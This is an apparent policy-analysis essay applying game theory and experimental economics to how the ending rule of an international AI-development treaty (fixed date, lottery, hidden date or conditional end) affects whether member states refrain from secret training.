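In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues kept the end date public but changed what the players know about each other. Member B thinks there is a small chance that member A always plays tit-for-tat, starting with restraint and then copying B's last move. Otherwise, A is an ordinary calculating player.

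If a calculating A ever answers restraint with defection, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player. Both members then know they are in the ordinary finite game, and both get 0 from then on. A therefore does better by imitating a tit-for-tat player while many rounds remain. B expects A to reward its restraint whichever kind of player A is, so B restrains itself too. Near the end, A has little left to gain from the imitation and may defect.

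Kreps and colleagues proved that there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and on how likely A is to be a committed cooperator, but it stays the same however long the game lasts. For the restraint game, if the chance of commitment is 10%, their formula places all defection in the last 53 rounds. If the chance is 1%, it is the last 503. (These figures apply to equilibria that the players could not replace with another that is better for one and no worse for the other.)

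Kreps and colleagues call their own bounds loose. In one of their examples, the formula allows ten rounds of defection where there should be only one. Conlon (2003), in *Hope springs eternal*, found that cooperation is possible in much shorter games. The necessary length grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the chance of commitment. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% therefore roughly doubles the necessary length, but raises the earlier bound about tenfold.

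In Salmi's hidden-date table, the uninformed members behave exactly like players committed to restraint until someone defects. If the end date were public but each member had a 10% chance of being committed in this way, then under the same equations, defection would be limited to the last five rounds.

With yearly reviews, the last five rounds are a quarter of a 20-year agreement but the whole of a five-year one. Reputation therefore protects long agreements much more than short ones. Members could strengthen a short agreement by checking on each other more often. Quarterly inspections would give a five-year agreement 20 rounds, and the last five would cover only 15 months. This helps only if inspectors can find a breach within the quarter and members respond at once.

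A lasting prize for the first defector makes the disguise harder to keep up. Suppose the prize is worth 17 points and nobody wins it if both members defect in the same year. A member can defect now for 20 points, including the prize, or wait a year, gain 2, and then try for the 20. It should stop waiting once it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to defect next year. A reputation that would last until the final few years in ordinary trade could therefore fail much earlier in an AI agreement.

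Reputation has one advantage over lotteries and hidden dates, which is that members can't get stuck in constant defection if the game is long enough. Cooperation then occurs in every equilibrium of the tit-for-tat model. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that this model predicted behaviour well in the laboratory. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) links the tit-for-tat model to the behaviour of some AI models, whose cooperation rate fell from above 54% in the ninth of ten rounds to zero in the tenth.

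### Whether states can have such a reputation

Cooperation can last even if B knows that A is not committed. In another example by Kreps and colleagues, A is almost certainly a calculating player and B almost certainly knows this, but A is not sure that B knows. A keeps playing tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because it gains from A's restraint. Two governments with good intelligence on each other could do the same for years.

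It is harder to see where the original belief would come from. A long record of compliance doesn't supply it, because a calculating government behaves exactly like a committed one until the end is near. If B initially saw a 10% chance that A was committed, it should still see a 10% chance after decades of full compliance.

A new government also inherits the treaty but may not share its predecessor's commitment to it, and the government in office during the final years matters most. A good record on trade agreements may be weak evidence of how a state will act when cheating could bring military dominance. Domestic laws against secret training, or a public that would punish a government for it, are probably better evidence, provided that these constraints would survive a change of government.

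A second model by Kreps and colleagues may suit AI better. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, as a government would if it feared losing control of its own system more than it wanted a lead. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds. But if one player is known not to have this preference, constant defection is the only equilibrium. Even when both might have it, constant defection remains possible, so the players must still expect cooperation from each other.

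Such beliefs might at least be durable. Conlon studied a world with no committed players, in which each generation watches earlier ones play and gradually learns that none exist. In a representative game of 19 rounds, the average belief that committed players might exist took a thousand generations to fall by one percentage point. States will have only a handful of AI agreements to learn from, so mistaken faith in each other's commitment, or mistaken cynicism about it, could last a long time.

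### Keeping the date secret

Somebody has to know a hidden date, or at least hold the sealed envelope that contains it. (If nobody can learn the date in advance, the arrangement is a kind of lottery.) The keeper might be a judge, a small committee or the head of the joint body, any of whom could be targeted with bribery, hacking or blackmail. Even a loyal keeper can reveal the date by accident. If the joint body offers new staff contracts only until 2034, or declines to renew the lease on a data centre, members will start to guess the date. Keeping the date from the body's own managers would prevent this, but they would then have to run the world's only frontier AI project without knowing when it closes. A treaty might also have to set a public limit, such as "no later than 2040", and members could then use backward induction from that limit. Whether a treaty may lawfully contain a secret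 term is a separate question.

A leak is likely to reach the member with the best intelligence service first. Suppose the keeper drew the sealed date using one-in-five yearly odds, so a member who doesn't know the date sees the same odds as under the yearly lottery. Member A has stolen the date, and member B knows this. In the restraint game, both members still cooperate until the last year, when A defects. A's expected total is 11. B's is 7, which is less than the 10 it would get if neither knew the date but more than the 2.4 it could expect from defecting now.

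The consequences are worse with a lasting prize. The largest prize that leaves restraint worthwhile for B falls from 7 to 5.75, because B now expects less from the agreement. For smaller prizes, the members cooperate until the end, but then A collects the prize. Nobody would collect it under a yearly lottery without advance knowledge. An agreement with a stolen end date could therefore look successful for years and still end in the outcome it was meant to prevent.

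A would also have an advantage in the preparation that the agreement permits. If being ready on the day the agreement ends is worth three times the yearly cost of readiness, a member that knows only that the agreement has a one-in-five chance of ending in a given year won't prepare, but a member that knows the date can pay for that year alone and make a profit.

Unequal knowledge can matter even more in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that in certain zero-sum games unequal knowledge can move the result to any point within a range. The restraint game is not zero-sum, but a race for military advantage after the agreement might come close.

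B may respond by trying to steal the date too. Salmi considers this case, in which one player knows the date and the other knows it with probability α. Long cooperation is still possible, but it depends on A continuing to think that B may not know the date, so a B that does know must sometimes refrain from defecting near the end.

A leak to the press would differ from a leak to spies because it could make the end date common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates common knowledge with students who each know that their teacher will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows, until one of them mentions it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the teacher from the remark, but now everyone knows that everyone knows. Similarly, two governments might both have stolen the date and gone on cooperating for years. If a newspaper then printed it and the keeper confirmed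 the story, the last year would become common knowledge, and backward induction would predict defection from that day on.

The keeper could refuse to comment on any report, true or false, which would preserve some doubt. The treaty could also require a new date whenever the old one became public. But a member that disliked the old date could then publish it to get another.

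## Theory: ending when a condition is met

An agreement that ends when a condition is met gives members no fixed date to defect just before. Whether this keeps members restrained depends on how well they can see the condition coming and how far they can hasten or block it. Both vary with whether the condition is an event that no member controls, a finding by an appointed body, or a state of the world that the members' own work brings about.

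### Who can see it, hasten it or block it

Suppose the agreement ends if a country outside it trains a model above the limit. No member decides when that happens, and if the members know little about the outsider's progress, the condition works much like a yearly lottery whose odds they have to guess. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) analyzes how the threat of such outsiders affects a cartel, a group of firms that cooperate to keep prices high. Two firms can keep the price up if each gives next period's profit at least half the weight of this period's. If there is a 50% chance each period that a newcomer arrives and wipes out the profit, the weight must be at least two thirds. The newcomer may arrive whether or not the firms cooperate, so a firm that cheats has less future profit to lose.

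Members are unlikely to foresee such an event equally well, because the one with the best spies will know most about the outsider. Nor is the event always beyond their reach. A member that wanted the agreement to end could sell the outsider chips, and one that wanted it to continue could sabotage the outsider's data centres. McAdams, in *Performance and Turnover in a Stochastic Partnership*, gives a commercial example, a car venture that General Motors and the Chinese firm SAIC founded in 1997. General Motors could decide for itself how much technology to share, but a change in Chinese rules for foreign carmakers might have removed its reason to share any. (The city of Shanghai owns SAIC, so those rules may have been less of an outside event for one partner than for the other.)

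The members could instead appoint a panel of scientists to decide whether AI development has become safe enough. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 and a clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI both relied on findings of this general kind. The panellists would be the first to know that a finding was coming, followed by their staff and probably the governments that nominated them. Governments can hasten or block a finding through appointments, pressure, and the evidence they choose to supply. If the panel rules only in December, it can't end the agreement in the other eleven months, and the whole year's risk of it doing so is concentrated in one meeting.

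A condition can also depend on the members' own work, for example if the agreement ends once they have built an inspection system that can detect any large training run. The researchers building the system can foresee its completion years ahead, and since they come from the member states, so can the governments. A member can hasten the end by lending its best researchers to the project, or delay it by withholding them.

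McAdams finds that partners have less reason to work at a venture if they expect a shock to end it soon, which makes the venture less productive and can end it sooner. An agreement that ends when an inspection system is complete may instead last longer and achieve less if members lose faith and withdraw their researchers, because the system would take longer to build.

### When the end comes into view

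Take an agreement that ends when the joint body has passed a series of safety tests, and suppose everyone can see which of three stages the work has reached. The hazard is 2% a year in the early stage, 10% in the middle stage and 50% in the late stage. In the restraint game with a lasting prize of 17 for the first member to defect, the highest tolerable hazard was 10%. If each stage lasted until the agreement ended, the members would face these figures:

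| Stage | Hazard | Expected total from restraint | Largest prize members could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 100 | 97 |
| Middle | 10% | 20 | 17 |
| Late | 50% | 4 | 1 |

In the late stage, restraint is worth 4, while a member that defects alone gets 20, including the prize. Both members therefore defect, and if neither wins the prize, both get 0 from then on. Without any prize, defecting alone would bring only 3, so restraint would continue even in the late stage.

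The failure can spread to the middle stage, because moving to the late stage ends restraint just as surely as the end of the agreement would. Members therefore have to add the chance of that move to the hazard. The middle stage was already at the limit, so any chance of that move makes restraint fail. If the chance is 10% a year, restraint there is worth only 10, and both members defect in the middle stage too.

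In the early stage, the agreement has only a 2% chance of ending each year, so restraint can hold with up to an 8% yearly chance of moving to the middle stage. At exactly 8%, restraint just holds and lasts ten years on average. At 15%, restraint is worth less than 12, so both members defect on the first day, even though the agreement has only a 2% chance of ending that year. If the members know in advance which year the early stage will end, backward induction leads them to defect from the start.

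If nobody could see which stage the work had reached, the members would know only that the agreement had not ended yet. With the same 8% chance of moving from early to middle and 10% chance of moving from middle to late, they would put the hazard at 2% in the first year, about 6% in the sixth and about 8% in the eleventh, and their estimate would never quite reach 10%. Restraint would hold until the agreement ended, after nearly 15 years on average. Members who can watch the tests eventually face a known hazard of 50%, although the tests proceed at the same pace in both cases.

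Hiding the joint body's progress from the governments that staff it would be very hard. Drafters might keep the exact pass mark uncertain so that members couldn't tell how close the agreement was to ending, and experimenters have studied groups that face uncertain thresholds. A more reliable method is to have the condition start a yearly lottery instead of ending the agreement outright. If each year after the tests were passed had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, members could watch the tests as closely as they liked and never face more than a 10% chance of the agreement ending that year. But the monopoly would then last an average of ten years after the condition was met.

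### Cartels in good times and bad

The example holds the prize at 17, although the value of breaking out would probably change as AI improved. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, where demand affects both what a firm can gain by cheating today and what it could lose later.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, considered firms whose demand rises and falls at random. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), sets out the reasoning. Firms see the level of demand before they choose their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for that period, which is worth most in a boom. As punishment, all the firms then return to ordinary competition permanently. The profit the undercutting firm loses through this punishment depends on average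 future demand, so it is no larger in a boom than at any other time. When demand is high enough, a firm therefore gains more from undercutting than it loses from the punishment.

The same could happen in the restraint game with a constant hazard of 10%, where restraint is always worth 20. If a scientific breakthrough raised the prize from 10 to 30 for one year, defecting would bring 33 that year, and both members would defect even though the agreement's prospects had not changed.

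Rotemberg and Saloner's firms avoid this by lowering their price in booms, which reduces the gain from cheating. An AI agreement could copy them by giving members something they would otherwise cheat to get, such as early access to the joint body's newest model. But a secret project, unlike a price, is all or nothing. In a variant where firms can choose only the monopoly price or the competitive one, Rotemberg and Saloner find that cooperation collapses in booms. Because the firms expect these collapses, they have less to lose by cheating at other times, and cooperation survives in fewer states of demand.

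*The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) lets expectations about the future change over the cycle as well. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, because a price war then costs them relatively little future profit. At the same level of demand, they charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising.

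Ivaldi and colleagues compare the two ideas in a market with two firms. Suppose demand swings 50% above and below its average. If the swings are random, the weight that firms must give to the next period to keep cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If a slump follows every boom, it rises to about 0.63, because a firm that cheats at the peak gains unusually much and faces punishment when it has little profit to lose. With longer cycles, cooperation is hardest at the start of a recession, "when demand is still high but declining".

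An agreement that ends just as AI becomes most valuable is in a similar position. The prize is as high as in Rotemberg and Saloner's booms, but the firms in their model know that the boom will pass and that the cartel can continue afterwards. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* separates these cases. It treats Rotemberg and Saloner's findings as applying to temporary changes, and it models longer phases of fast and slow growth. Near the end of an AI agreement, members have little future cooperation left to lose, so Haltiwanger and Harrington's model fits better. Even their recessions are too mild a comparison, because demand later recovers. The closest match is a market about to collapse, where, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, there is almost no future left with which to deter cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner's model is a better fit for a breakthrough that comes mid-agreement and does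 not bring the end closer.

Growth in the value of AI can help sustain an agreement if the members share it. In Ivaldi and colleagues' two-firm example, steady growth of 20% a period lowers the necessary weight from 0.5 to about 0.42, while a steady decline of 20% raises it to about 0.63. Members who receive more from the joint body each year likewise have more reason to keep the agreement going, but they may be tempted to defect when those benefits are about to stop.

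How much a member gains by defecting also depends on its spare capacity. A firm whose factories are already full can't serve its rivals' customers, so it gains little by undercutting them. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, finds that small enough capacities can overturn Haltiwanger and Harrington's result. *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* reverses their pattern of prices in a model where firms choose their capacity beforehand and capacity is expensive. In an AI agreement, the equivalent of capacity is chips and data centres. Permitted preparation would remove this constraint as the end approached, which is a reason to limit such preparation. But scarce capacity also makes it harder for the other members to respond to a breach.

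### Pushing the condition one way or the other

Members may disagree about when the agreement should end. Suppose membership is worth 2 points a year, governments value next year's benefits 5% less than this year's, and opening AI development to everyone is worth W points to a particular member. That member gets W from opening now and 2 + 0.95W from waiting a year, so it prefers to open now if W is more than 40.

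A member with a strong chip industry and a W of 60 loses 1 point for each year of delay, so it will push to have the condition declared met. A member that expects to fall behind and has a W of 10 gains 1.5 points a year, so it will push for further tests. Both can do this without breaching the agreement. Members can also change sides. One that uses permitted preparation to raise its W from 30 to 50 will go from wanting delay to wanting the agreement to end.

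How much they can achieve depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose that five experts vote each year, that the condition does not yet hold, and that each expert independently has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that it does. The chance of a mistaken end that year is then:

| Votes needed to end the agreement | All experts honest | One expert always votes to end it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 100% |
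| Three | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Five | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Requiring all five votes nearly eliminates mistaken endings, but it lets a member that controls one expert block the end forever. A majority rule is harder to abuse in either direction. If each honest expert has a 90% chance of recognising that the condition has been met, a three-vote rule has a 99% chance of ending the agreement within the year, or 95% if one expert always votes against ending it.

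Even under majority rule, the side that wants an early end has an advantage, because a wrongful declaration ends the agreement for good, while a wrongful refusal lasts only until the next vote. A member that influences one expert has about a 42% chance of getting a mistaken end within ten years. If it influences two, it has a 27% chance in a single year. If the other members knew about those two experts, they would have to treat 27% as the hazard, and the largest prize they could resist would fall to about 4. Manipulating the condition could therefore also lead to secret training. Real experts read the same reports and often make the same mistakes, so a majority offers less protection than it does in these calculations.

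A government can sway the experts' finding without corrupting them if it can influence what they measure. If the condition is a safety test, members that want to open can press for an easier test or have the joint body train its models to pass that particular test. Members that want to delay can find new risks the test leaves out. Some of those risks will be real, which makes it hard to tell obstruction from caution.

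Drafters can weaken these motives by changing who benefits when an agreement ends. In *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016), pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either partner could walk away. If one did, both received fixed payments, which were unequal in some versions. When the partner who left got the larger payment, the vast majority left at the first opportunity, although on average both would have earned more by staying and defecting. Far fewer left when the partner who stayed got the larger payment.

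Cooperation was very high when an arbitrator gave the larger payment to whichever partner had cooperated more. The arbitrator based its decision on the players' actions, and nobody could lobby it. A treaty could still apply this principle by giving members with a clean record better terms after it ends, regardless of who pressed for it to end.

### What comes after the end

Better terms for members that behaved well can do more than discourage lobbying. Benoit and Krishna's 1985 theorem shows that players in a long enough game of known length can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, provided that each has a better and a worse equilibrium in the one-round game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, summarises the proof. The players plan to play the better equilibria in the final rounds.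 If one of them cheats shortly before then, they instead play the equilibrium that is worst for the cheater. The number of final rounds doesn't grow with the length of the game, so in a long game they hardly affect the average payoff.

In the earlier example of open and closed markets, the members' relations after the agreement supplied these equilibria. Let D be what a member loses if those relations settle in the worse way. If cheating brings about the worse settlement, restraint with a hazard of h is worth 2/h + D, compared with 20 for taking the prize of 17. The members then need these values of D:

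| Hazard | Smallest D that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 100% (known last year) | 18 |

With a D of 16, members would continue to show restraint through all three stages of the earlier example, including the late one. With a D of 18, they would do so even in the last year of a fixed term, and they could publish the end date. What happens after the agreement ends may therefore matter more than when it ends.

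If relations between the members don't offer a large enough D, the members can create one. Benoît and Krishna suggest a joint bank account. In their example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma pay in at the start, and the account has grown to 8 by the end. They split it equally if both have cooperated, but a player who cheats gets nothing. Cheating in the last round would gain a player 3 but lose them their share of 4, so neither cheats. In the restraint game, each member's share would have to grow to at least 18. At 5% interest over 20 years, each member would have to deposit about 7 points, or three and a half years' worth of membership benefits.

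With a single payout, a member whose secret project is still undiscovered on the last day collects its share like everyone else. Benefits that continue for years afterwards, such as chip supplies or market access, are safer because the other members can withdraw them whenever they discover the breach.

Smith shows that not every member needs to have something to lose directly. In a three-player example, only one player has two different equilibrium payoffs at first. The threat of the lower payoff can make that player act against its immediate interest, which gives a second player something to lose. Those two can then put pressure on the third. The second player can be influenced only in games of at least five rounds, and the third only in games of at least nineteen.

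In an AI agreement, one member might depend on another for chip-making machines, and that supplier might depend on trade with the rest. The rest could threaten to cut off that trade to persuade the supplier to withhold the machines if the first member cheats. But Smith proves that if no such chain reaches a member, that member gets the same payoff in every equilibrium as it would in a one-round game, however long the agreement lasts. A state might be in this position if it could make its own chips and did not need the others' markets or goodwill.

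The members must also be willing to carry out the threat, even when they can renegotiate after a breach, a case studied in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993). If closing the markets hurts the victim as well as the cheat, both are better off if the victim forgives the breach, and a member that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. The joint account partly avoids this problem, because a victim that receives the cheat's share has no reason to give it back.

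An advantage of conditional ends over lotteries is that drafters can choose a condition that leaves a good settlement available. Suppose the agreement ends when inspectors can detect any dangerous training run. The members could then inspect one another, and each would know that cheating beforehand might lead to an open race instead. A lottery could end the agreement before such inspection was possible, leaving the race as the only outcome. If the agreement instead ended when the joint body had built AGI, a member that seized the system at that moment might need nothing from the others, and D would be close to zero when the prize was greatest.

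## Experiments with known, random and hidden endings

In 1950, Dresher and Flood ran an early prisoner's dilemma experiment on two economists, who cooperated more than the theory predicts. Later experimenters have mostly used students. In a typical study, a player meets an anonymous partner for a match of several rounds, then plays more matches with other partners, and is paid in proportion to the points earned. Players often cooperate even when they know which round is the last, but very few still cooperate in that round.

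### When players know the last round

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students in Bielefeld play 25 matches of ten rounds each. In each round, each player earned 60 pfennigs if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices by intercom and wrote down their reasons.

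At first, few managed to cooperate. In the third match, only 4 of the 18 pairs cooperated from the start and then switched to defection near the end. In the thirteenth match 16 pairs did so, and in the last five matches 96% did. But once the students had learned to cooperate, they began to cheat earlier. In match 13 they planned, on average, to defect in round 9.2, and by match 25 this had moved forward to round 7.4. (When a partner defected first, the experimenters had to work out the other player's plan from written reasons and stated expectations.)

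Selten and Stoecker explain the shift with a model of learning. A player whose partner defects first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next match. A player who defects first can't tell how long the partner would have kept cooperating, and may wait a round longer next time. Because the second effect delays defection, cooperation need not disappear completely. After 25 matches, the average round of planned defection ranged from 5.5 to 9 across groups.

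Andreoni and Miller's data seemed to show the opposite. Their 14 players also played ten-round matches, but over 20 matches the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from this and four other experiments, with 340 players in total, and found that players were learning two things at once. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperation and defection, but with practice they settle on a plan to cooperate until a certain round, or until the partner defects, and to defect from then on. This removes many early defections, so the average first defection moves later even as experienced players plan to defect sooner.

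Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 212 New York University undergraduates, most of whom played 30 matches. Matches lasted four or eight rounds. In both games tested, two cooperators earned 51 points each per round, and two defectors earned 39 each. In the "easy" game, defecting against a cooperator earned 63 and left the cooperator with 22. In the "difficult" game, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

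For each game, Embrey and colleagues also calculated how likely a player must think it is that the partner will cooperate until someone defects, if starting with cooperation is to pay as well as constant defection. In the easy eight-round game, a pair that cooperates throughout earns 96 points each more than a pair that always defects. Cheating a cooperator from the start earns only 24 more, and cooperating with a constant defector costs 17. Cooperation is worth trying if the player sees at least a 19% chance that the partner will cooperate. The results were:

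| Game | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

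The middle two games require the same trust, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly, although one game was twice as long as the other. Longer games seem to have helped here because they gave players more to gain from cooperation, rather than because people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds, as many researchers had assumed. A longer fixed term might therefore make members more willing to start with restraint, even if their analysts could reason back from the last year.

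The end-game problem would remain. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten matches played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 matches. In that game, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated in the first round, but only 20% did so in the fourth and 1% in the last. In the other three games, overall cooperation soon fell below 10%.

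Results were more hopeful when real players had longer experience. Embrey and colleagues describe an online experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. Defection moved earlier at first, but cooperation had largely stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a good deal of money. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schneider and Weber in which players could choose the length of the relationship. Conditional cooperators were more likely to choose long relationships, and these produced more cooperation when chosen than when imposed. A state's willingness to accept a long term could therefore be weak evidence of its intentions, although a state that planned to cheat could also accept one.

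### Random endings against fixed ones

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the effect of a random ending from the effect of the game's length in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued. The chance of continuing was one half or three quarters, so matches lasted two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, matches had a known, fixed length of two or four rounds. No two players met in more than one match.

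Once the players had some practice, from the fourth match on, they cooperated at these rates:

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, after two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| Random, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Known, after four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

A random ending after an average of four rounds raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points in the first round and 24 in the fourth, compared with a known four-round ending. The gap also grew with experience, as cooperation fell from 32% in the first match to 21% in the last under the known ending, while it rose from 40% to 46% under the random one. These results are the clearest experimental support for ending an agreement by lottery.

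Dal Bó also tested the threshold for cooperation using two games. In the first, two cooperators earned 65 points each and two defectors earned 35 each. In the second, they earned 75 and 45. In both games, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 100 and left the cooperator with 10. By the same reasoning that gave c/b in the restraint game, sustaining cooperation requires at least a 54% chance that the match will continue in the first game and 45% in the second. With a 50% chance, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second.

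The players responded to a fairly small difference in the odds, but most of those above the threshold still failed to cooperate. Even with a three-in-four chance of continuing, both players cooperated in only 21% of rounds in one game and 26% in the other. Cooperation also declined within a match, although the odds never changed. One likely reason is that some pairs stopped cooperating in each round and didn't resume. A lottery with constant odds keeps the incentive for restraint steady, but it can't restore cooperation after one side breaches an agreement.

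Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared a known end, an unknown end and two random endings, and found no significant effect on cooperation rates. A later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation*, describes the two random endings as having a high and a low chance of continuing. All the players had at least 22 rounds, and the random rule took effect only after that. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of a lottery that starts on the first day, but a useful comparison for a treaty that guarantees many years before the first draw. Members of such a treaty might behave much as they would under a fixed term until the guaranteed years were nearly over.

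Players may also pay less attention to the stated odds of a match continuing than to how long their earlier matches lasted. In *Match Length Realization and Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games* (2022), Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer reanalysed a large collection of experiments with random endings. The odds were the same for everyone within a treatment, but some groups happened to have long early matches and others short ones. Players whose early matches had been long cooperated more in later matches. In some studies, these chance differences in match length changed the size or even the direction of the difference between treatments.

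This matters for a lottery because the first draw may end an agreement after a single year. Governments might then trust the next such agreement less, even if its odds were identical. The guaranteed minimum term discussed earlier could prevent this. Dal Bó's players already leaned towards pessimism. When he asked people to estimate the length of a match with a random ending, 93% gave the correct average or a lower number. But Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that players defected more when they expected longer interactions, even at the same discount rate. They compared several ways of running random endings, so the effect of length may depend on how the experimenter sets up the game.

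These players could see exactly what their partners had done. In Wilson and Wu's experiment, which used the same one-in-five chance of ending as the running example, students saw only whether their joint project had succeeded. A project succeeded 98% of the time if both partners worked, 50% if only one did and 10% if neither did, so a failure was grounds for suspicion but did not prove that anyone had cheated. According to Wilson and Wu, players in earlier experiments with such uncertain evidence usually waited for several bad results before punishing, and soon went back to cooperating.

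When Wilson and Wu gave partners the right to walk away at a heavy cost to both, cooperation increased and hardly anyone left. When leaving became less costly, many more partners left but cooperation did not rise further, so both sides did worse overall. A treaty's withdrawal clause might work similarly, supporting restraint only if members expect withdrawal to harm them enough that they rarely use it.

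### When players can react almost instantly

The best-known evidence against random endings comes from games in which players can change their choice at any moment. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues compared matches lasting exactly 20 or 60 seconds with matches that ended at random but had the same average length. A player could respond to a defection within a fraction of a second. Cooperation was at least as high with fixed endings as with random ones.

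Players who knew when the game would end still defected just before it did, but with practice they learned to defect later, whereas Selten and Stoecker's students had learned to defect earlier. Uncertainty about the end therefore doesn't always help, and in fast games it can do some harm.

The restraint game shows why the length of a round matters. Suppose both members of a five-year agreement plan to defect in the last round. If rounds last a year, a member gains 1 point by defecting a round earlier, on top of the 8 it would otherwise earn. If rounds last a week, it gains about 0.02 points on top of nearly 10. Few people would defect early for so little. Friedman and Oprea used similar reasoning to explain why cooperation rose sharply in their continuous-time games. Embrey and colleagues compare those games with eight-round versions.

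Members of an AI agreement could respond quickly if one of them expelled inspectors or openly shipped forbidden chips. Bigoni and colleagues' results suggest that a public end date might do little to encourage such breaches until shortly before it arrived. A secret training run is more like a slow game, because the other members may not find out for months or years. Random endings seem most useful against secret breaches, although slow detection also lowers the hazard that members can tolerate. Faster inspection would help under either kind of ending.

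Group size also affects cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran continuous-time games with groups of different sizes. They adjusted the payoffs so that cooperation required the same minimum patience in every group, but larger groups still cooperated less. A rule that supports restraint between two governments may therefore fail among ten, even if the payoffs give each government the same incentive to cooperate in both cases.

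### Hidden endings

An experimenter who fixes the last round without announcing it cannot control what the players believe about it. Dal Bó makes this objection to earlier studies with undisclosed endings, and the founders of a treaty with a secret end date would face the same problem. A better experiment gives players some information about the ending without making it common knowledge.

In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) gave one player the true length of the match and the other a number five rounds lower, but neither player knew which number they had. Suppose the match will last 20 rounds, player A receives 15 and player B receives 20. A knows that the match will last 15 or 20 rounds, while B knows that it will last 20 or 25. Both know that the match must end by round 25, but A thinks it possible that B allows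 for a 25-round match, and that B might think that A allows for 30. The players therefore have no commonly known last round from which to reason backwards.

If the match goes on into round 16, A learns that it will last 20 rounds. B still doesn't know whether it will last 20 or 25, so B has reason to keep rewarding A's cooperation. A can therefore wait until round 20 to defect. In theory, mutual cooperation until the second-to-last round is an equilibrium, and so is constant defection. In the experiment, many players cooperated beyond the round given by their own number. This supports the general idea behind Neyman's and Salmi's models, that cooperation can survive even when everyone knows the game is finite. It also suggests that people don't need to follow long chains of beliefs to benefit from a lack of common knowledge.

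In a later experiment with a game of 7 to 17 rounds, Bruttel and colleagues let players choose whether to learn which round would be the last. They recruited 384 students in Jena, each of whom played two matches. The game slightly favoured one side, so the two players earned 11 and 14 points if both cooperated and 6 and 8 if both defected. Whatever the partner did, defecting earned one player 4 points more than cooperating and the other 7 more. Players were told whether their partner had chosen to know the last round under some rules but not others.

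On average, 78% of players asked for the information, although ignorance on both sides might have helped them cooperate. The last two rounds were very different for pairs with and without it:

| Who knew the last round | Cooperation in the second-last round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

Pairs in which neither player knew when the match would end avoided the final collapse in cooperation and cooperated more in the first round. After round four, their cooperation fell below that of informed pairs, even though no match could end before round seven, but the difference in the middle rounds was not statistically significant. Over the whole match, uninformed pairs did not cooperate more or earn more. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that players who feared that any round might be the last defected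 early to protect themselves.

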